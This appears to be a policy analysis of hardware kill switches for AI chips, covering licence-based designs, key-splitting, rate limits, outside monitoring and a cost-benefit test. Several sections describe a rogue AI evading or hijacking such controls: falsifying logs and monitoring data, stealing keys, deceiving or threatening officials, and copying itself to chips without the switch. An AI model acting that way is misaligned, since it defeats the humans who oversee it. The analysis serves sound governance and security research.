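A shutdown mechanism that is hard to hijack can probably be built, though the designs are largely untested. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways of controlling AI through its hardware and classed chip-level off-switches as plausible but lacking working prototypes. The most promising protections against hijacking are to divide control of the switch among several organisations and to limit how much any one order can stop.

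Most designers have focused on preventing the chip's owner from removing the switch and continuing to use the chip. This protection does not stop a hijacker, and it can make a hijacking worse, because an owner who cannot remove the switch cannot bypass it when someone else misuses it.

### Licences that firmware checks

In January 2024, the RAND Corporation and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) each published a report proposing offline licensing. This licence-based switch needs no internet connection because the chip's owner can load each licence as a file.

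In RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, a chip with an expired licence would run at 1% of its normal performance. An AI service that usually answered in one second would then take more than a minute and a half, so most customers would consider it broken. CNAS estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would need another four years to spread widely enough. Even if the firms had started in January 2024, the chips would not be widespread enough before mid-2029.

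*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) examined a faster route, which is to put the licence check in firmware. A chip maker could then add it to chips it had already sold, perhaps within a year. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 already had the main security features this would need. The chip accepts only signed firmware and blocks a return to an older version.

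The licences resemble those that O'Gara and colleagues describe. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, or about eight days for a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second. After that, the chip checks for another licence and stops computing if there is none.

An honest owner could store several licences to keep working through an outage at the regulator. But Petrie lists stockpiling among the possible attacks, because stored licences could also let an owner keep running chips that the regulator wanted to stop. The suggested remedy is for the regulator to demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more, but that would also shrink the honest owner's reserve.

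Two signing keys matter in this design. The regulator's key signs licences, so a thief who copied it could run chips without permission but could not stop anyone else's. The manufacturer's key, which signs firmware, would be more useful for sabotage because a thief could use it to approve firmware that rejects every licence. The thief would still have to get that firmware onto the chips.

The firmware design is also vulnerable to physical attacks on the chip. Petrie expected such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. That may deter a small smuggler, but a government could afford the equipment.

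### Thousands of switches in one chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, tried to make physical attacks much harder. Instead of one check in firmware, thousands of "security blocks" would sit throughout the chip's circuitry. Each would control something small but essential, such as the direction in which a piece of data travels. A block works as follows:

1. It generates a random number and sends it out, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises the chip.
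2. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuits, then adds to its allowance of operations.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When none is left, the block stops doing its job and the chip no longer computes correctly.

A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. To bypass the mechanism, a chip's owner would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie points out that this design reverses the usual situation in computer security, where defenders have to succeed every time and an attacker only once.

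However, the blocks do not protect the signing key. A thief with the key can produce licences that all 10,000 blocks accept. Petrie recommends keeping keys in tamper-resistant devices, requiring several parties to cooperate to use them, and giving different batches of chips different keys. Those measures would be just as useful with a single block per chip.

Someone who wanted to stop the chips would do better to destroy the private key than to steal it. If every copy were lost, the chips would be permanently disabled, because nobody can replace the public key built into their circuits. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Each backup makes the key harder to destroy but adds a place from which it could be stolen.

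A power cut also disrupts the main design more than the firmware version. A block's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip is switched off, and an old licence does not match a new random number, so the owner cannot keep licences in reserve. If each chip has 1,000 blocks, as Petrie assumes in one calculation, a data centre with 20,000 chips would need 20 million new licences before it could resume work. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to allow time to restore a broken connection or carry the licences in on a storage device, but this helps only if the chips stay switched on.

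Petrie acknowledges several other problems. A flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work. Operators of a secret data centre might not want to send out about 10 kilobytes of random-looking data with each request, because someone could hide stolen information in it. Outsiders would also have to examine how the manufacturer designed and made the chips and installed the keys before they could trust the result.

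### A second processor to guard the first

A third design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), was designed with more attention to hijacking because it was meant to be acceptable to rival governments. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a simpler "guarantee processor", which would monitor everything that entered or left the chip. This processor could report on the chip's work, for instance by proving that a company had not trained a model above an agreed size, or it could block work that broke a rule.

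Governments could adopt only the reporting, which Petrie and colleagues say would give them no new coercive power. If they also wanted an off-switch, it would have to use licences, because an owner could block any shutdown command sent to the chip. A chip without a current licence might stop completely or allow only certain uses.

New rules would need signatures from a set number of parties, so no single government could impose them on everyone's chips. The companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), suggests that a small change might need a simple majority, while replacing the software completely might need a larger one. The enclosure could respond to a break-in by erasing its keys or destroying the chip, but it would have no connection through which anyone could trigger this remotely, so a foreign hacker could not use it to destroy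 large numbers of chips.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install an update every few months or stop working, which would keep their security current. But every chip would then stop if the parties that sign updates failed to agree on one, or if an attacker kept enough of those parties offline.

FlexHEG is also the most ambitious of the three designs. Petrie and Aarne estimated that new chips with built-in guarantee processors would displace older ones in frontier AI 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work. O'Gara and colleagues say that protecting hardware from state-level attackers remains an open problem. Ansari adds that a single guarantee processor would be a single point of failure, and that no published work shows how much it would slow the AI chip.

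### Dividing the power to give orders

Suppose five organisations each hold a signing key, and a chip shuts down only if at least three of them have signed the order. Each year an attacker has a 2% chance of capturing each key, and capturing one doesn't make capturing the others more likely.

There are 10 ways to choose three holders from five, so the chance that the attacker captures exactly three keys in a year is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98², or about 0.0077%. Adding the chances of capturing four or five brings the total to about 0.008%. With a single holder, the chance would be 2%, more than 250 times as high.

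Genuine orders also become more reliable. If each holder is unavailable 5% of the time, an order fails only when at least three are unavailable at once, which happens about 0.12% of the time. With one holder, it would fail 5% of the time. The number of signatures required determines how much of each kind of protection a scheme provides:

| Signatures needed | Chance per year that an attacker captures enough keys | Chance that too few holders are available |
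|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.4% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0000003% | 23% |

With licences, a false shutdown is a danger when key holders are unavailable, rather than when keys are captured. A regulator that required all five holders to sign, to prevent forgery, would be unable to issue a licence 23% of the time. Long licences would cover short absences, but a saboteur might find it easier to keep one holder offline for a month than to steal a key.

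An intelligence service could also steal keys one at a time over several years. If nobody noticed the thefts or changed the keys, the chance that it had at least three after ten years would be about 4.6%. Replacing the keys every year would cut that ten-year risk to under 0.1%. Replacement is difficult when the public keys are permanently built in, but a single signing key can be split into pieces that are renewed without changing the public key.

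### When the holders share a weakness

All these figures assume that the holders are independent, which may not be true in practice. Suppose all five use the same signing software, and each year there is a 1% chance that an attacker finds a flaw that opens every copy. The yearly risk of misuse then rises from 0.008% to about 1%, so having five holders only halves the risk of having one. Even a 0.1% yearly chance of finding such a flaw would be more than ten times the risk from separate attacks on the five holders.

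Shared staff cause the same problem. If one contractor maintains the signing computers at three of the organisations, an attacker has to bribe only one person. Shared services also make shutdown orders more likely to fail. If all five organisations rely on a cloud company that is down 1% of the time, orders fail about 1.1% of the time instead of 0.12%.

The number of licences could create a shared weakness. In Petrie's calculation for the embedded design, a million chips each have 1,000 blocks, and every block needs two licences a day. That comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Officials could not review each one, so computers would have to sign licences automatically for every chip on an approved list. If all five organisations used the same list, someone who could delete names from it could stop chips without capturing any keys.

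Dividing the regulator's key also achieves little if the manufacturer's firmware key remains undivided. In the firmware design, the chip's software contains the rule for which signatures are required, so anyone who can replace that software can reduce the requirement from three signatures to one or none. The FlexHEG proposal partly addresses this by requiring several parties to approve updates to the guarantee processor. Outsiders would still need to check that nobody could reprogram the AI chip another way.

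The holders would be truly independent only if they had different software, staff and suppliers, were in different countries, and each checked the reason for a shutdown from its own sources. This would be expensive and would slow down an emergency order. Choosing the holders may also take longer than writing the software. Ansari notes that no prototype exists even for the related idea of requiring several parties to approve a large AI training run, and that nobody has settled what should happen when one of them fails to respond.

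### Limiting what one order can do

No arrangement of keys is perfect, so a cautious designer would also limit the damage a false order could do, for example by giving each region or batch of chips its own key. If a million chips were divided equally among 20 regions, one stolen key would expose 50,000 of them rather than the full million.

Separate regional keys do not reduce the average loss. If each of 20 independent keys has a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year, there is a 33% chance that at least one will be. Small losses become more common, but a total loss becomes very unlikely. This is still an improvement, because other regions could lend computing power to one that had lost its own. Applying the three-of-five rule in every region would cut the chance of losing any region to about 0.16% a year, as long as the same people did not run all 20 systems.

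Rate limits, like those on Britain's smart meters, work best inside the device that holds the signing key, because that device can count the stop orders for all chips. If it signed at most 5,000 a day, an intruder who controlled it would need 200 days to stop a million chips. The intruder could bypass the limit by copying the key to another machine, so the device must also be built never to release the key.

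A delay would give owners time to appeal. An order to stop one data centre might take effect immediately, while an order covering a whole country waited for two days. If the chips stop unless someone cancels the order, an attacker can force a shutdown by blocking the cancellation. Requiring a second set of signatures after the two days would be safer, because a chip that received no further message would keep running. However, someone trying to evade a genuine shutdown could then block the second message.

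### Slowing chips and protecting essential uses

A switch could slow a chip instead of stopping it completely. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, call a full shutdown a single point of failure and propose restricting the chip's use of its own memory. In their simulations of an older Nvidia chip, the A100, cutting certain memory resources to one-eighth reduced the speed of language-model work by up to 80%. Most of the other programs they tried, such as graphics and scientific calculations, slowed far less.

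This would spare users whose work had nothing to do with AI, but a false order could still seriously harm those who depended on AI. A service that lost 80% of its speed could handle only a fifth as many requests as usual. If it was already busy, most customers would wait in a growing queue or get no answer. The chip would still need to recognise a genuine order to slow down, so the signing keys would need just as much protection. Ma and Forzani have tested the idea only in simulation, and they leave the question of who may trigger it to others.

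Some uses could be exempt from shutdown. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a "bill of rights" for chip owners. Small groups of chips might always be allowed to run, as might models that the authorities had approved as safe. A hospital could then keep using an approved diagnostic model even if a hostile state captured the licensing system, because nobody could withdraw the exemption.

That permanence is also the main drawback. If researchers later discovered that the approved model could help someone design a weapon, the authorities could not withdraw permission either. Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could fix a security flaw in the permanent rules without the chip owners' cooperation. The exemption also has to be large enough to help the hospital but too small for smugglers to do useful work.

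### Letting outsiders test the design

The flaw Blaze found in the Clipper chip is a good argument for letting outsiders examine a design, which can be done without publishing its keys. The FlexHEG proposal would make its designs open source for this reason. Petrie wanted researchers independent of the chip makers to attack the firmware design before anyone used it, because the makers would want to keep costs low and avoid disrupting their customers.

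Academics among the 18 experts interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) said that hardware companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to test their products. One interviewee described a laboratory that does 90% of its attack testing on open-source hardware, because such hardware is easier to study and its makers are more willing to respond. A law requiring a switch could make this kind of testing a condition of approval. Testers should try to shut down an honest owner's chips as well as to bypass the switch on a smuggler's.

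### How far can anyone trust the chips?

All three licence designs depend on trusted hardware, the parts of a chip that are supposed to protect secrets and enforce rules even against the machine's owner. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's AI chips can do this. They argue that without a major effort, which might include replacing millions of chips, built-in enforcement features will "likely have irreparable design flaws". At $30,000 each, replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

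Their opinion carries extra weight because one of them, Gabriel Kulp, was also the lead author of RAND's 2024 report on licensing. They point out that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated leading companies' security features. Chip makers also have commercial reasons to put speed ahead of security, and they often cannot fix a hardware flaw after manufacture.

Baker and colleagues allow that existing features may turn out to be secure enough, and that a long programme of work could produce better ones. Some products have already improved. Owners could once remove Apple's restrictions from iPhones fairly easily, but by 2024 the publicly known methods worked only on phones with software several years out of date.

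Recent research supports their caution. In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks that use a device attached to the machine to extract secrets from the trusted hardware in server processors. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), fixing the underlying weakness requires changing the processor. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted one of the most basic secrets in a server processor, so an attacker may not need to open the machine.

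These attacks were on general server processors, not AI chips. But AI chips work alongside such processors, and Ansari notes that the H100's system for proving its identity and software relies on the trusted part of a server processor. *TEE Anchor* also points out that machines in guarded data centres are better protected against physical attacks. This should reassure an honest owner worried about intruders, but it does not help a regulator worried about the owner, because the owner employs the guards.

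These findings mainly suggest that a determined owner could escape a switch or fake a report about what a chip was doing, which weakens the case for the switch without making it any safer. None of them shows that a hacker could shut down a million chips.

### Watching the chips from outside

Baker and colleagues describe an alternative that leaves the AI chips unchanged. Separate devices would record what goes in and out of the chips. For example, a network tap would copy some of the data passing between machines, and other sensors would measure their power use. Computers trusted by both sides would then rerun random samples of the work to check whether the data centre had done what its owner declared.

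Such devices can be much simpler than an AI chip, and engineers can replace them if they find a flaw. The two sides would agree on a public design and take apart a random sample of devices to look for hidden functions. Baker and colleagues would usually keep the devices off the internet, partly so that an outsider could not send a message to many of them at once. A saboteur who captured the system might falsify its reports, but could not use a device that only copied data to switch anything off. If the devices revealed a violation, governments would have to respond by other means, such as sanctions or cutting the power to a building.

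Separate hardware has to infer what a chip is doing from the outside, so it might miss a small amount of forbidden work. Monitoring every chip closely could require millions of devices. The most thorough taps would need access to connections inside a server, which would mean redesigning equipment that chip makers regard as secret.

Researchers made some progress on these problems in 2026. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimated that tapping the connections between a data centre and the outside world would initially cost less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre. Tapping the much heavier traffic inside is harder and would probably have to begin gradually. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI,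 describes a complete system. It gives the most sensitive tasks to small, simple devices and leaves the heavy computing to ordinary machines, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) warns that taps must intercept all or almost all communication with the AI chips. A cheating owner might look for a way to send information that bypasses the taps, and closing off every route is itself a difficult engineering problem.

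Some newer devices would limit or carry a data centre's traffic as well as monitor it. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on restricting how quickly chips can exchange data, which could prevent them from training a large model while letting them run a finished one. A group called Amodo has built a working prototype of such a limiter. In *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, all the data centre's traffic would pass through a checking device that neither side would have to take on trust. But a device that data must pass through can interrupt the traffic if it fails. An attacker who took over enough limiters or checking devices might halt a data centre without touching its chips. Designers would again have to choose between fail-open, where traffic continues when a device breaks, and fail-closed, where it stops.

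Baker and colleagues also suggest a way to use licences without giving a foreign government a kill switch. A country would use a small, known group of its own chips to approve licences for the rest. The foreign government would monitor all communication with that group, so it would see every licence but could not refuse one. Saboteurs might still attack the approving chips, so some backups would need to be in highly secure places. This would suit a treaty between two governments better than a campaign against smuggling, because a country that wanted smuggled chips could approve licences for them.

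## When would the protection be worth the added risk?

A mandatory kill switch would be worth the risk if it stopped enough otherwise unstoppable AI disasters to outweigh the false shutdowns it made possible. Chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers already have a good deal of power over AI systems, and attackers can already try to steal it. The switch should therefore be judged by the protection and risk it would add to today's controls.

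### The control that companies already have

A chip maker's power over chips it has sold comes mainly from updates. On some Nvidia GPUs, a small security processor starts first. The driver, the program a server uses to operate its GPU, gives this processor the location and signatures of the next piece of firmware. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the processor authenticates that firmware before running it, and the firmware then loads the software that manages the GPU.

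Some of a GPU's firmware sits in its own flash memory and the driver loads the rest, according to an answer on Nvidia's developer forum in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* A routine driver update can therefore change what runs on the chip. If Nvidia signed an update that made its GPUs stop working, the GPUs would accept it, but each owner would still decide whether to install it. This fits the company's statement to Reuters, quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*, that no feature of its GPUs lets Nvidia "or a remote actor" disable them.

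Updates can also disable chips by accident. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that version 1.6.0 of the firmware for one family of servers might, in a certain security mode, make a GPU "fall off the bus" during start-up, so the server can no longer find it. Once customers who use Nvidia's secure computing features have installed version 1.8.0, they have no supported way to return to 1.7.1 or earlier. Blocking old versions stops attackers from bringing back known flaws, but a customer with a faulty new version may have to wait for Nvidia to fix it.

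Nvidia can also withdraw its approval of a chip's firmware. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what a remote attestation reports, including whether the firmware's certificate is still valid and, if it was revoked, why. Revocation does not stop the chip, but a bank that sends confidential work only to chips that pass attestation would have to stop using it. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far such powers go. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together how the secure mode of one GPU generation works from scattered sources because Nvidia publishes so few specifications.

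Cloud companies own their machines, so they can stop a rented server without an update or the customer's agreement. Sastry and colleagues note that many already run software that enforces rules across a data centre, so remote enforcement does not have to be built into the chip. They would prefer regulators, rather than cloud companies, to decide when to cut a customer off, because the companies earn money by letting customers stay.

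AI developers are speeding up their own shutdown procedures. Axios reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform, the company began requiring staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI wants to make shutdowns fully automatic in severe cases. An intruder who could fake such an alert might then be able to stop the company's work even if no law required a kill switch.

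### What a mandate would add

A chip-level mandate would extend shutdown control to every chip of a given model. At present, a malicious update affects only owners who install it, and a cloud company can stop only its own machines. A mandatory switch would also work on smuggled chips and on chips whose owners never update them.

A stop command that every chip had to obey would also work faster than an update, because it would leave data centres no time to test it. Careful data centres try an update on a few machines first, which gives them a chance to notice that something is wrong.

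The switch would also last as long as the chip. Today, a customer who distrusts a vendor can keep using old firmware, though without security fixes, and one who distrusts a cloud company can move to another. Neither could remove a switch designed to resist removal.

Finally, more organisations would hold keys. Nvidia would still have its firmware key, and the regulator would have one as well. If either key could stop every chip, and each had a 0.2% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one being stolen would be about 0.4%. A third such key would raise it to about 0.6%.

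A duty on AI companies to keep their own off switches would change much less, because no outsider would receive a key.

A chip-level switch could fill a gap in existing powers. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system. Cutting grid power might not be enough either, since in two recent events backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

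Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a powerful model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also gives the firm false logs, so nobody there notices. The model's developer has no control over the agent, and the data centre's operator might refuse to act without a court order. A regulator with a chip-level switch could stop the agent without waiting for either, provided it knew which chips to stop.

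### The case for being able to halt AI

MIRI has made the most ambitious case for a shutdown capability. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that companies are on course to build AI that far surpasses people, without knowing how to control it, and that human extinction is the likely result. They argue that the world may need to halt the most advanced AI work for years or decades. Because the necessary laws, institutions and technology would take a long time to build, and the first clear warning might come too late, they say governments should start building an "Off Switch" now.

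People can accept this argument without agreeing that a halt is necessary. Someone who thinks the danger is unlikely might still want the option, just as a town may pay for a fire brigade without expecting a fire this year. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon of MIRI told Canadian MPs that building an off switch "doesn't mean it would shut down all AI development". In its *Summary* (2026), MIRI expects many narrower uses, such as medical research, to continue even during a long halt.

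However, MIRI's Off Switch is much broader than a kill switch in a chip. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists controls inside chips alongside other measures, such as closing chip factories and confirming the closure with satellite images and electricity readings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes MIRI's model treaty, which centres on limiting the scale of AI training and restricting some research. A government could accept the whole argument for a halt and still prefer inspectors and local power switches to a remote kill switch.

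Barnett and Scher also leave open the question of how to protect the Off Switch from illegitimate power grabs, human hackers and a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. They warn that false alarms could be costly.

### The case against, and AI as an attacker

Critics can accept that AI is dangerous and still oppose a remote switch, because it might fail against the worst AI systems while leaving everyone else open to sabotage. Sastry and colleagues, who support many other uses of computing power to govern AI, write that remote enforcement "may only be warranted if the expected harm from AI is extremely high". Even then, they would restrict it to particular kinds of AI development and situations where speed matters. They also worry that governments could abuse a central authority's power over computing, or that companies could turn it to their own advantage.

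Sastry and colleagues count a misaligned AI among the possible attackers. It might try to shut down the software searching for it, the computers people need to respond, or the chips running a rival AI. Like a human attacker, it could steal the key or deceive the officials who hold it.

A captured switch might also be useful to an AI that could survive the shutdown. Suppose a rogue AI had copied itself to 5,000 older chips without the switch, while its human opponents depended on a million newer chips that had it. Shutting down every chip with the switch would then hurt the humans far more than the AI.

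The AI might instead try to stop the switch from working. Colgan and colleagues suggest that it could compromise the computers that would carry out the order, or falsify its monitoring data so that nobody gave the order. It could also persuade or threaten the people in charge. They point out that an adversarial AI would try to make several safeguards fail at once, so such a failure would not necessarily be bad luck.

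An AI that was very good at mathematics might find a way to forge signatures, in which case dividing the key among five organisations would not help. Petrie recommends putting several kinds of check in each chip, some using different cryptography and some using none. That makes it harder for an AI to keep forbidden chips running, because it would have to pass every kind of check. But if one failed check is enough to stop the chip, each additional kind also gives a saboteur another way to stop it.

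### What else could stop a rogue AI?

The case for a switch is stronger if the alternatives are worse. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) examines three things the United States might do, alone and at short notice, against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity.

One option was to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimated that a strong pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. The pulses could wreck power grids and communications that people need to survive, and other nuclear powers might mistake the attack for the start of a war and retaliate. The pulses might not even stop the AI, because the walls of a data centre could shield the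 computers inside.

Another option was to shut down the internet by disrupting the systems that route traffic and look up addresses, or by disconnecting the main exchanges and undersea cables. This would interrupt banking, public safety, traffic control and military operations. People would have to organise their response without the internet, while a capable AI might find other ways to communicate. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, not remove it.

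Vermeer also considered releasing specialised AI programs, either to use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed or to hunt it down and delete it. He expected this to damage infrastructure less than the other two options, but the programs might escape human control themselves. He suggested building a kill switch into one type so that people could remove it afterwards. But he thought the switch might be optional, partly because the rogue AI could discover and use it.

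He concluded that none of the three was likely to be reliable and that prevention and advance planning mattered more. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, and did not assess a switch in AI chips.

Even a worldwide shutdown of AI chips would do less collateral damage than nuclear detonations or an internet shutdown, because power, telephones and ordinary computers would keep working. A licence-based switch could also stop chips in unknown locations that a stop command might never reach. It would not stop an AI that could run on ordinary computers or older chips.

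### A simple test

A rough calculation helps to show what supporters and opponents disagree about. It compares the harm that a switch would prevent in an average year with the harm and expense it would cause. The switch is worth having if:

**r × q × H > a × L + C**

- r is the chance that the switch works when someone needs it.
- q is the chance, each year, of a disaster that the switch could stop.
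- H is the harm that the disaster would do.
- a is the chance, each year, that someone misuses the switch.
- L is the loss from that misuse.
- C is the yearly cost of building and running the system.

In an invented example, the chance of misuse is 0.5% a year, and misuse would cost $400 billion, perhaps from a 20-day outage costing $20 billion a day. The expected loss from misuse is therefore $2 billion a year. Running the system costs another $1 billion a year, bringing the total to $3 billion a year.

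Now suppose the switch has a 50% chance of preventing a disaster that would do $10 trillion of harm. It would then save $5 trillion on average each time such a disaster threatened. Dividing $3 billion by $5 trillion gives 0.06%, so the switch is worth having if the yearly chance of the disaster is higher than about one in 1,700.

This makes the switch look like a bargain, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. The following table changes one at a time.

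| Changed input | Disaster must be likelier than | Why someone might choose this value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06% a year | |
| r = 0.05 | 0.6% a year | The AI has copied itself to chips without the switch |
| H = $100 billion | 6% a year | The disaster is a severe cyberattack, not a global catastrophe |
| H = $1,000 trillion | 0.0006% a year | The disaster could kill a large part of humanity |
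| a = 5% | 0.42% a year | Hostile states and AI systems are determined attackers |
| L = $40 billion | 0.024% a year | Most users have a backup |
| C = $10 billion | 0.24% a year | Chip makers have to redesign and replace hardware |

### Which inputs are in dispute?

The largest disagreement is about q and H. MIRI regards extinction as the default result of building superhuman AI soon, so it would enter a high probability and an almost unlimited harm. Bambauer and Nguyen, who called the rogue-AI scenario science fiction, would presumably enter a probability close to zero. No disaster of this kind has happened, so neither number can be estimated from past cases.

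If H includes extinction, almost any value of q justifies the switch. But the same reasoning would justify any other measure with even a slight chance of preventing extinction, so it cannot show that a kill switch is the best one. Another use of the money might prevent more disasters. For example, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient instead of trying to restrict the pace of AI progress.

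The value of r is also uncertain, partly because nobody will use a switch against an AI whose behaviour seems normal. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, in work connected with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The monitoring missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight every time. If officials noticed only half of real disasters in time, r would be 0.5 even for a switch that worked perfectly.

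A switch is also likely to work best against less harmful disasters. Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical cyber agent runs on hardware that investigators could identify, so r might be 0.8, but the harm might be only $50 billion. A nationwide switch with the original costs would be justified only if the annual probability of such an incident were above 7.5%. The false shutdown would also cost eight times as much as the incident.

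A narrower power suits incidents like the cyber agent much better. Suppose officials could stop only one data centre at a time, so that misuse would cost $1 billion, and the system cost $100 million a year to run. The power would then break even if the yearly chance of such an incident were only about 0.26%. This supports Feldgoise and colleagues' advice that officials should look for the least disruptive measure that would end an incident.

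Today's controls also affect the calculation. Suppose they would already stop four in five of the disasters that a new switch could stop. The switch then adds protection only against the rest, so r falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the yearly chance of disaster needed to justify the switch rises to 0.3%. But if four-fifths of the misuse risk also exists already, because someone could steal the chip maker's firmware key, a falls to 0.1%. With both corrections, the necessary yearly chance is 0.14%.

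The possibility that an AI could use the switch matters most when r is low. Suppose that, in 10% of disasters, the AI captured the switch and used it to increase the harm by half. On average, this would add harm equal to 5% of H. That would be small compared with the benefit if the switch prevented half of all disasters, but if it prevented only one in 20, the added harm would cancel the benefit entirely, and no value of q could justify the switch.

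Governments have the most influence over L, the loss from misuse. They can encourage users to keep backup plans, such as manual dispatch for ambulances. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advised organisations to make such plans because a shutdown could disrupt work around the world. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) goes further and recommends keeping AI out of critical infrastructure and other places where shutting it down would cause severe losses.

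New chips would take years to replace older ones, but the cost of developing the switch would begin at once. The relevant value of q is therefore the risk in the 2030s rather than today. People who expect AI to become much more dangerous by then will find a switch more attractive, unless they expect the disaster to come before the switch is ready.

The test also ignores who bears the risk. A government might find the switch worthwhile because it protects the whole world, while a foreign hospital bears part of the risk of a false shutdown and has no vote. If the government had to compensate those harmed by wrongful shutdowns, it would count that risk as its own.

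### Sabotage between rival states

The calculation is harder when the likely misuser is a rival government. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a country racing to build AI that could dominate the others would have its project sabotaged by its rivals. They might begin with cyberattacks or by corrupting the model's training, and in an extreme case might destroy data centres. Governments that expected this response would not start the race.

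Barnett and Scher doubt that such deterrence would be stable. Each country would have to detect a forbidden project and stop it before it succeeded. Each project would also need enough security to keep out terrorists but not enough to keep out rival governments. They ask whether there is an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers".

A kill switch shared between countries might be worth the added risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* suggested that countries including the United States, Britain and China build a "symmetric international off-switch" that could quickly deactivate AI systems worldwide. This would give governments a less violent option than a missile strike, and they would not need to deliberately leave their data centres insecure.

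Whether a kill switch would deter reckless development depends on who could use it. If two rival governments can each stop the other's chips without permission, each can punish the other for racing ahead, but can also start a war by shutting down computers that the other's factories, banks and armed forces need. If both have to agree to every shutdown, neither can attack in this way, but a government that breaks the rules can refuse to approve its own shutdown. The switch would then be useful only against a danger that both governments feared, such as an escaped AI.

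A switch that either government could use alone would be most dangerous in a crisis. If a shutdown would cripple the other side's ability to respond, each government would have a reason to act first. Exempting military chips would reduce that temptation, but a government could then build the forbidden AI on them.

The value of the protection also depends on how quickly the chips stop. With 30-day licences and evenly spread expiry dates, only a third of a country's chips would stop within ten days. That would be too slow if the country needed just ten days to finish its project. A stop command would be fast enough, but its speed would also make it more useful than licence expiry for a surprise attack.

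A shutdown whose cause was uncertain could be dangerous even if no government had ordered it. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they needed to establish who was responsible before they could shape an international response. If half of a country's AI chips suddenly stopped, its leaders would have to decide whether to blame a hacker, an AI, a software fault or a rival, possibly while much of their analytical software wasn't working.

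MIRI rates the risk of war as high in a world that relies on threats of sabotage and low in one with an agreed international off switch. The low rating assumes governments cooperate to build the switch and share control of it. If one country imposed a switch on chips it sold to others, the buyers would face the threat of sabotage without the protection of an agreement.

L should also include the possibility of war. If each misuse had a 5% chance of starting a war that cost $20 trillion, the average loss would rise from $400 billion to $1.4 trillion. If the other values stayed the same, the protection would be worth the added risk only if the chance of the disaster were above 0.16% a year, instead of 0.06%.
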